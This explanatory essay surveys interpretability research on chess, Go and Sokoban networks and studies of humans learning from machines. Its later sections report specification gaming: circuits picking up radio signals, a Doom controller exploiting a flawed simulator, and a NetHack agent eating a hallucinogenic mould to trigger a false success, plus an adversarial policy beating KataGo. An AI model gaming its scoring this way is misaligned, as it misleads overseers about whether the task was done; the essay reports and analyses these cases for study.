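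Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Castled kings are usually safer, so a probe for king safety might only be detecting whether the king has castled. The information may also have no effect on the move, just as a speedometer needle shows a car's speed but doesn't control it.

In an intervention, researchers change some of the network's activations and see whether its move changes. They can set the activations to zero (ablation), swap in those from another position (patching), or add a chosen pattern to them (steering). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats probes as useful clues but says that a real explanation must predict new examples and be testable by interventions. Interventions can also mislead, because a large change may put the network in a state that never occurs in play.

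### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was a good place to look for human concepts because it was trained without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed it for the components of an older Stockfish version's evaluation formula and for 116 other concepts, such as forks and pins. They probed every layer at many points in a million-step training run.

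The network contained many of the concepts. From the tenth layer, a probe could account for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and it became more accurate in later layers. The network was therefore looking ahead at least a little before any search.

The concepts appeared in a fairly human order. AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Many other concepts became readable in the network at around 32,000 steps, when king safety and the mobility of the pieces also began to help predict its evaluations. It settled on standard opening moves between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

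The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these results. His account, which fits the probe results well, was that the version from 16,000 steps lost because it evaluated material poorly, while later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated king safety.

In four separate training runs, AlphaZero settled on two different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. In two runs the network gave about 90 per cent of the probability to one reply, and in the other two it gave almost as much to another. Both replies are good, so chance seems to have decided which one it favoured.

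Much remained unexplained. Probes failed to detect some concepts, many of them about pawns. They detected others, including threats, easily in early layers but less well in later ones. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the network no longer used this information and had discarded it, or had stored it in a more complicated form.

Some of the probes' errors were informative. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for a capture in the middle of an exchange, because its search will play the exchange out, but AlphaZero's network has to evaluate such positions itself.

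McGrath and colleagues could look only for concepts they already had, so their method would miss anything AlphaZero had learned beyond human chess theory. Their probes also measured only correlation. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched for new concepts in the same program.

### The move after next

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used interventions to study Leela's network with its search switched off. The network picks a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has stored about one square without editing the others.

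Researchers collected 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

To test this, the researchers made a copy of each puzzle with a slight alteration, such as a missing piece, that changed Leela's top move. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the activations for one square from the altered puzzle into the run on the original.

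The researchers measured the effect in log odds, which are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. At the tenth layer, patching the square where the *third* move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50 per cent to only about 37.

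They also found part of the route this information takes. An attention head is a component that passes information between squares, using a table with an entry for each pair. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the entry for those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, far more than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. A probe could also identify the third move's square 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for an untrained network.

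This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But the researchers chose hard puzzles that Leela solved, and in 83 per cent of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also say they cannot describe the algorithm precisely.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the earlier study and found signs of the fifth move and, more faintly, the seventh. Leela also seems to consider more than one line of play. In puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares of one often made Leela choose the other. The head that was so important in the earlier study mattered less in other kinds of puzzle.

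Cruz also found an example of the speedometer problem. Probes could read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but patching the activations at those squares had no clear effect. Either Leela doesn't use the information directly, or it does so in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

### Right answers that the network drops

Researchers can find the look-ahead without being able to predict the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, switched off Leela's later layers and read out the move it would have played at that point. The early layers favoured greedy captures, and somewhat later ones favoured checks. When its moves were read out about halfway through, the network had a rating of about 1,030, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

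In 8,648 hard puzzles, a middle layer had the correct answer but the full network played something else. (By similar criteria, the full network solved 23,601.) Most of the correct answers involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. The third move's square mattered as before, and in 97 per cent of cases the part of the network that estimates the result rated the position after the correct move higher.

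The researchers suspected that the last layers favoured safe moves too strongly. They steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions it had dropped. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised its success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed.

This supports their explanation but does not prove it. Puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions, so making the network play more aggressively should help even on puzzles that no layer had solved before, and the steered network did solve about a third of those. Still, steering in random directions helped much less, so the improvement doesn't come only from disturbing the network.

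With its search switched on and enough time, Leela finds the dropped answers again. The problem lies in the network alone. Anyone who tried to forecast the network's moves from its look-ahead would wrongly expect it to play the sacrifice.

### A planner in a warehouse

The most complete explanation so far comes from Sokoban, a simpler game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

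Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no search program and no built-in model of what each move would do. They used probes on the network to try to predict, for every square, which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it. The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route was blocked, the network replaced it. Making the network wait a few steps before moving gave it time to improve the plan.

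The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added patterns to the network's activations that meant "never step here" along the short route, and another pointing towards the long route. The player took the long route and still solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer was changed. Similar changes to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. Random patterns worked in 4 to 34 per cent.

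According to the revised version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), most of the levels in that test did not need long-term planning. The paper's own probes used harder levels that a greedy player cannot solve.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to explain how the weights produce the plan. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. The weights copy that number to the next square in the same direction, which extends the route. Walls add negative numbers, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. If two directions compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

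The researchers used this account to get the network to solve a level it could not solve before. It had trained on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they made its route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. This is better evidence of understanding than a label on a channel, because a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to suggest a change that worked.

The same work shows that probes can be misleading. The researchers tried to change where the player went, using both the earlier probes' patterns and the channels they had identified directly. The channels worked 53 per cent of the time and the probes' patterns 21 per cent. The probes had also picked up channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the relevant ones.

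Even so, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues thought that 37 channels, including those 21, did not hold the plan. When they cleared the stored numbers from all 37, the solve rate still fell by about 10 per cent.

### Splitting a network into features

A single activation in a chess network may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a substitute for each layer with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. They call these units features and hope that each will stand for one thing.

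Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. Three chess players rated the consistency of the positions that activated each unit, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's original units averaged 2.05.

Researchers can name a feature without fully understanding it. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each feature they selected and checked it against real positions. Simple rules, such as "the opponent's knight is here", matched their features perfectly. Another feature seemed to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatened mate. The queen did threaten mate there in 67 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active for only 10 per cent of all such threats. Other features may cover the rest, in which case "queen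 threatens mate" is too broad a name for this one.

The researchers also traced one of Leela's mistakes to features that overrated the need for defence around a white pawn. White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but Leela gave this move 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. This is a single position, but it fits what Sandmann and colleagues found in an older Leela network by a different method.

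Hand-picked features can make a network look more readable than it is. *Chessformer* (2026) reduces this problem by showing the first 20 of the 8,192 features from each layer, taken in an arbitrary order. It describes them as highly interpretable. But they come from Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players, so human ideas are less surprising there than in AlphaZero.

A description of how such a network works may also hold only under the conditions in which it was made. Maia-3 has a setting for the strength of player it should imitate. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this setting from 700 to 2500 without changing the weights. The computation behind a knight fork (a knight attacking king and queen together) moved an average of 0.88 layers deeper into the eight-layer network. The shift was smaller for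 forks by other pieces, and there was a slight shift even for blunders.

Biologists use the same technique on protein models. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou applied it to ESM-2, a network that learns by filling in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They found features for binding sites and common structural patterns. Some of these features were active at places where a protein database was missing labels. Such features can show what the network has learned about natural proteins.

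### Do human concepts disappear in the later layers?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) draws the more dramatic conclusion that a chess network's early layers "think like humans" and its late ones "think like aliens". The researchers probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search, looking for six concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). In the early layers, the probes were right up to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, they were usually right 50 to 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would score about 50.

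The fall in accuracy is real, but the probes could have missed a lot. This network takes in a position and a proposed move as 79 symbols and has separate activations for each. Two of the three probes read the activations of only one symbol, the one the network uses to judge the move, so they could have missed information about a knight outpost stored under any of the other 78.

The third probe did read all 79, and its accuracy fell too. But it combined the activations crudely, giving each symbol a single weight for all 1,024 of them. Even on standard chess, it scored only 57 to 67 per cent, while the best probe scored 77 to 86. Since it does badly even where the concepts are easy to find, its drop in accuracy is poor evidence that they are missing elsewhere.

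The network may also use the concepts in earlier layers and drop them later. Its last layers have to evaluate a move, and they can do that without keeping all the information behind the evaluation. In the last layer of Leela, Lin and colleagues found features that mark where the moving piece starts and lands, and others that show whether the position is good or bad. A probe for knight outposts might find nothing in these features, even though any chess player would understand them.

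Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. They report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drops in their results are smaller, between 1 and 12 percentage points. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probes were trained on standard positions. The network also plays much worse at Chess960, which is better evidence that some of its skill depends on familiar positions.

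To show that a network has alien concepts, someone would have to find one, work out what it responds to, and change the network's play by altering that concept. A failed search for six human concepts shows that the easiest way of reading a network works less well in the layers closest to its decision, but not that the network has alien concepts.

### How much of the play can anyone explain?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of a strong network's moves people can explain. The published percentages measure other things, such as how many channels have labels or how many puzzle results change when someone cuts a connection. Researchers have labeled three-quarters of the channels in the Sokoban network, but that doesn't mean they can explain three-quarters of its moves.

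A fair test would use the explanation to predict the network's moves in new positions. It would also compare those predictions with those of a simple rule, such as "it recaptures whenever it can", because many moves are easy to predict without looking inside the network. The test should cover whole decisions because, as the dropped puzzles show, a correct explanation of one mechanism can still predict the wrong move.

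The look-ahead studies use tactical puzzles, which have one clearly correct answer that researchers can check within a few moves. None of these studies has traced a long-range judgement, like the one behind AlphaGo's Move 37, through a network.

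## Can people learn what the machine has found?

Labelling the parts of a chess network doesn't make anyone better at chess. In 1988 Donald Michie, who had earlier described the human window, suggested judging learning programs partly by their effect on people. His weakest standard requires only that a program improve with experience. A stricter one also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols that people can read. The strictest also requires people to perform better after learning from that description.

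AlphaZero meets the weakest of Michie's standards but fails the next, because nobody can read its weights. But pupils sometimes learn from a teacher who explains nothing. Researchers can apply Michie's strictest test by measuring how well the pupil does afterwards.

### Looking for ideas without names

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach ideas taken from inside AlphaZero to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

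The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a list of weights that gives each position a score. A probe works the same way, but it starts from a concept that people have already named. To find unnamed ones, the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences. From any position, its search produces a best continuation and many worse ones. They looked for a direction *v* that scored the best line at least as high as a worse line at every step *t*:

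*v* · *z*ₜ(best) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(worse)

Here *z*ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy such conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which usually leaves most weights at zero. They also added worse lines that branched off later, to rule out more accidental solutions. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between those might be arbitrary.

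The researchers chose the positions from AlphaZero's games, picking ones where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. An idea that separates two such strong versions is probably one AlphaZero learned late.

This produced far too many candidate concepts, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught. They collected positions where the concept applied and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of them. They trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

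The researchers then tested the concepts for novelty by running the network on positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns of activity and the human games 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero patterns than from the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates after both filters.

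The novelty filter compares only games, so it would count an idea as new even if grandmasters knew it, as long as it rarely came up in their play. The players missed three-quarters of the puzzles at the start, which is better evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar to them.

### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

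| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

All four players improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but that error looks too small. Because players solve whole puzzles, an average gain of 0.85 with this split of results means the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance is still an unlikely explanation,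 but the result is much less secure than the reported error would make it.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes no human control group. The researchers compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but they did not run a similar test with people. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the four players simply learned that the answers tended to be strange, since someone who has just scored 0 out of 12 with natural moves has a good reason to try unnatural ones.

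Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They argue that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway, so the puzzles would not have changed their habits much. That is plausible, but the study had no control group to test it. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that the best players can get closer to AlphaZero's choices after a fairly short look at its analysis, but not that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had found.

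### Learning a move without a rule

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, where Black could attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour leaves the pawn on h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. Four moves later, White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually counted as six together, and still has the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

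In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero played a quiet move, queen to d2, mainly to prepare a pawn sacrifice on b4, even though the sacrifice would open lines near White's own king. The grandmaster missed the move but afterwards explained clearly that it kept a black knight from squares where it would cause trouble, protected a pawn, and put the queen on a better square for the b4 advance.

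So the player could explain each move after seeing it, but it is much harder to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. That describes much of good chess, and they admit that the exact connection isn't clear. Yet this grandmaster went from solving none of the concept's four puzzles to solving two of four new ones.

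If the players did learn these concepts, they learned them from examples, as people learn to recognise a face, and without a rule they could pass on. That falls short of Michie's strictest standard, which still requires the machine to express what it knows in symbols. Krenn's physicists got further with their program's work on entangled photons, because they learned a rule they could write down and extend by hand.

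### Putting the plan into words

The former world champion Viswanathan Anand said in 2026 that people can still disagree with a chess program, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". Cui, Ling and Ng quote this remark in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) and test one remedy. For each chess puzzle, they used the program Stockfish to find the best moves against several possible replies. OpenAI's language model o3 then turned this small tree of moves into a written plan.

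Thirty university students played puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics with no help, with o3's plans, or with the book's solutions. Their score, from 0 to 1, was the chance of winning that Stockfish gave them at the end. In the harder version of the test, the opponent tried three replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled worst.

| Help | Against the program's top reply | Against the worst of three replies |
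|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Machine-written plan | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The machine-written plans closed more than half of the gap to perfect play when the opponent played as the program expected, but only about a quarter in the harder test. The book did slightly better in that test, though the difference is small compared with the variation among students. A plan can describe the main line well and still leave the reader unsure what to do after an unexpected reply.

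The names of ideas were not much use by themselves. On a separate set of puzzles, o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with a list of relevant themes, such as "fork", and 0.813 with a written plan based on Stockfish's lines. This suggests that labelling a network's concepts may not be enough to teach them.

This experiment comes closer to Michie's test in one way, because the machine's advice is in words. But the students had the plans in front of them while they played, and Cui and colleagues did not test them later without the plans. The experiment therefore shows that written advice helps, but not that the students learned anything lasting. The puzzles also involve ordinary tactics that people discovered without machines.

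A rule that people can easily read may still teach them nothing useful. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes chess strategies as short logical rules. It learned them from 1,297 moves by beginners, and the rules imitate beginners better than random play does. The researchers leave to future work whether reading such rules improves anyone's chess.

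### BinProp and the nearby positions

A language model can always produce a reason for a move, and the reason may be true of the position but irrelevant. In October 2026 Press and Golubev published a way to detect such reasons. In one of their examples, the model's reason amounts to "Black has a pawn on d6". This is true after Stockfish's preferred move and false after a weaker alternative, so it distinguishes the two moves. But it is still true if Black plays the good move and then loses the advantage a few moves later, so the pawn can't be what makes the position good.

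They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and another move lost it. The language model had to express its idea, or motif, as a small piece of code that answers true or false for any board. It saw four boards from good continuations and four from the weaker ones. The researchers then tested the motif on 24 new boards:

- Eight came from good continuations, where the answer should be true.
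- Eight came from continuations of the weaker move, where it should be false.
- Eight were "nearby negatives", which followed a good continuation until a later mistake lost the advantage. The answer should be false here too.

A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any group. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged only 3.1 per cent when the researchers simply asked it for motifs.

The BinProp method collects motifs before explaining any particular move. The model proposes one motif in each of 100 rounds, and BinProp checks it on 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, the player is ahead in material in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if it is over one percentage point more common in the winning positions and doesn't largely repeat a better one. To explain a move, it picks motifs that are generally useful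 and fit the particular case.

This raised the scores of all eight models. Fable 5 had the best result, with a large rise from 3.1 to 29.6 per cent, but that is still low. Code that answered true or false by tossing a coin would average about 35 per cent on this measure. The measure unfairly favours random answers, because they often differ between two similar boards, while a real feature of the position usually gives the same answer for both. A score of 29.6 per cent is still not impressive by itself, though the comparison doesn't make BinProp's motifs worthless.

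There is better evidence that the scores mean something. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and used them to choose the better of two continuations. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

Fifteen titled players, none of them grandmasters, also compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, includes an even split. The players often disagreed, and any two of them chose the same explanation only 63 per cent of the time on average. On questions where they were unanimous, they preferred BinProp's in 74.6 per cent of only 71 choices, and that interval also includes 50 per cent. These results suggest a preference but don't establish one. The study didn't check whether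 either kind of explanation improved the players' chess.

BinProp measures whether an idea helps to tell good positions from bad ones. It doesn't examine Stockfish's internal workings, and Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't show whether an explanation reproduces the program's reasoning. Stockfish may choose a move for numerical reasons while BinProp correctly identifies that the move leads to a dangerous passed pawn. That explanation may be good enough for a student, but perhaps not for someone trying to predict what Stockfish will do in an unusual position.

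Most of the motifs are also ideas players already have, such as a material lead or a pair of bishops. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that people lacked, and had trouble describing the ones they found. BinProp has less trouble describing its motifs, partly because it stays closer to known chess. Even so, 19 of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas, and one of them can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn or an attack on the king. Claude Opus 5 scored almost as well, at 29.1 per cent, and 20 of its 30 motifs contained a single idea each, which a teacher would probably prefer.

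### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for about ten years, on a much larger scale than in any of these experiments. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes AI programs as ubiquitous in serious study, both as tutors and for reviewing games. In the interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver said that professionals study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and that these have become the norm in top-level competition.

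To measure whether this made them better players, researchers use a strong program to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the program's own best move. The smaller the difference, the better the professional's move. Shin and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' moves improved after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and *Computers and chess masters*, a review of this research, notes that the increase in new moves accompanied better decisions.

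*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) is the review's source for the size of the gain. It reports that the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

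Two points matter because they apply to the average move, and a professional makes about a hundred moves in a game. But a program rates the moves, so a player who simply copies programs will score well. Since programs are much stronger than people, copying them should usually lead to better results too.

The evidence from professional Go includes a comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacked. Players doing military service in South Korea had no access to the free program. According to the review, they did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it much more likely that the program caused the improvement, although the soldiers probably also had less time to study Go.

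### Copying or understanding?

A professional could improve on all these measures by memorising a program's opening moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched an AlphaGo Zero-like program's choices much more often since 2017, when such a program became available to the public. Players who copied and remembered its solutions would produce this pattern. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where positions recur often enough for memorised moves to be useful.

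New moves don't prove understanding either. A move that is new to professional games can still come straight from a program the player consulted before the game.

Shin and colleagues tried to work out how much of Go players' improvement came from copying the program. By their calculation, about 40 per cent came from moves that matched the program's choice, which players could have memorised. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were better than the moves people used to play. Players may have memorised some of those too, because Go programs usually show several good candidates. But that much improvement would be hard to explain by copying alone.

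*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) covers 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean Go professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. At first, the players could study only the moves in AlphaGo's published games. Later programs showed them the estimated chances of winning and the continuations behind a choice. Their play improved only after they could see this analysis. The later programs could also analyze any position a player entered, so some of the benefit may come from getting answers on demand.

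Later in the game, positions are too varied to memorise. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. They use KataGo to predict who will end up with each point, then add a stone at a random empty point and see which groups of stones and disputed areas change together. They record the strength of these links in a table of numbers, or matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is high when one move can affect many fights at once, and they call this strategic tension.

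Professionals' games since 2016 have more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and nearly as much as games by the program Leela Zero. The players don't seem to have achieved this by copying simple habits, such as playing further from the previous move, since they now play slightly closer to it.

But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues link it to early programs such as Crazy Stone, which seems doubtful, because those programs were still much weaker than professionals. The rise was sharpest from 2016 to 2019, so AlphaGo and its successors probably sped up a change that was already under way.

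High tension is a sign of skill only if the players can cope with it. Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, and random play has even more for most of the game. Professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions, but they still don't handle them as well as the programs do. In balanced positions, professionals' error rate rises steadily through the late middle game, while the rate for a group of tournament programs stays low.

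### Learning an idea and declining to use it

Poker players had an easier lesson to learn from Libratus, because a one-line sum shows what share of overbets can be bluffs, whatever the size of the bet. Dharna and colleagues say that overbets were not part of top-level poker when Libratus played in 2017. Professionals now make them routinely. Libratus isn't the only reason, because players also study with solvers, which are programs that calculate nearly unbeatable strategies for particular situations. Real hands are much more complicated than that sum, so players have to simplify the solvers' strategies.

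The Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra reported success in one tournament with ideas borrowed from Diplodocus. This is a single player's account, but the improvement it describes is the sort Michie had in mind. Zijlstra refused to copy the program's risky naval opening in full, although he understood it and could have played it. A test based only on his results would count this as a failure to learn.

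## How can people tell an insight from a fault?

A Go professional who copies a program's strange-looking move is betting that the program has found something people missed. The bet is usually good, but only because the program is strong. Suppose a program gets 2 per cent of its moves wrong, and that 80 per cent of its mistakes look strange to an expert, compared with 10 per cent of its good moves. About 14 per cent of its strange-looking moves are then mistakes, seven times its overall rate. The other 86 per cent are good, so the professional should still copy strange-looking moves. If the program got half its moves wrong, 89 per cent of the strange-looking ones would be mistakes.

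A solution's strangeness is not evidence that it is good and, if anything, is a mild warning. Someone has to check the solution, and a machine that searches for high scores may find a way to pass the check without solving the problem.

### The circuit that was a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which takes a known time to discharge. Paul Layzell left capacitors out to see whether evolution could manage without them. Like Adrian Thompson with his tone circuit, he tested every candidate on real hardware, using ten transistors plugged into a board of computer-controlled switches.

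Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to select. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, as well as a steady signal at the right frequency. The computer measured each circuit for two thousandths of a second, long enough for a correct one to complete 50 cycles.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but when the researchers checked their output on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, the signal was weak and its frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the waves had stayed steady just long enough for the circuits to score well.

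The working oscillators were harder to explain than the radios. Bird and Layzell could not say exactly how the oscillators kept time, and swapping the transistors for supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while he was measuring them, because they used the oscilloscope as a path for their current. But the researchers could tell an oscillator from a radio without knowing how it worked, because they could see on the oscilloscope whether its output was steady.

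### Winning inside the simulator

A simulator can reward the same kind of false success. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player tries to dodge them. The network learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. The researchers then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation and tried it in the real game.

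In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move so as to make it disappear. Neither trick works in Doom. The imitation was wrong about situations that had rarely come up in random play, and the controller had learned to get into them.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100:

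| Randomness setting | Average score in the imitation | Average score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in Doom, slightly more than the controller with the best practice score. At the setting in the first row, the imitation monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn from. That isn't really a case of clever cheating, but anyone who chose a controller by its practice score would still have chosen the worst of the five.

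A simulator that has caused no trouble so far may still have loopholes that a better search will find. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than earlier programs. When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. The monsters around it then kept changing appearance, and when one happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring code recorded a success. Earlier programs had trained in the same game without finding this loophole.

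### Beating KataGo with bad Go

The best-studied fault in a superhuman program is in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program much as AlphaZero was trained, except that it always played against KataGo instead of itself. The attacking program could use the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but could not see the network's weights.

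The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo was playing without search. This ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a simple restriction on passing and trained the attacker again. Its second method exploited a real misjudgement KataGo made about Go.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. Often the estimate drops only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

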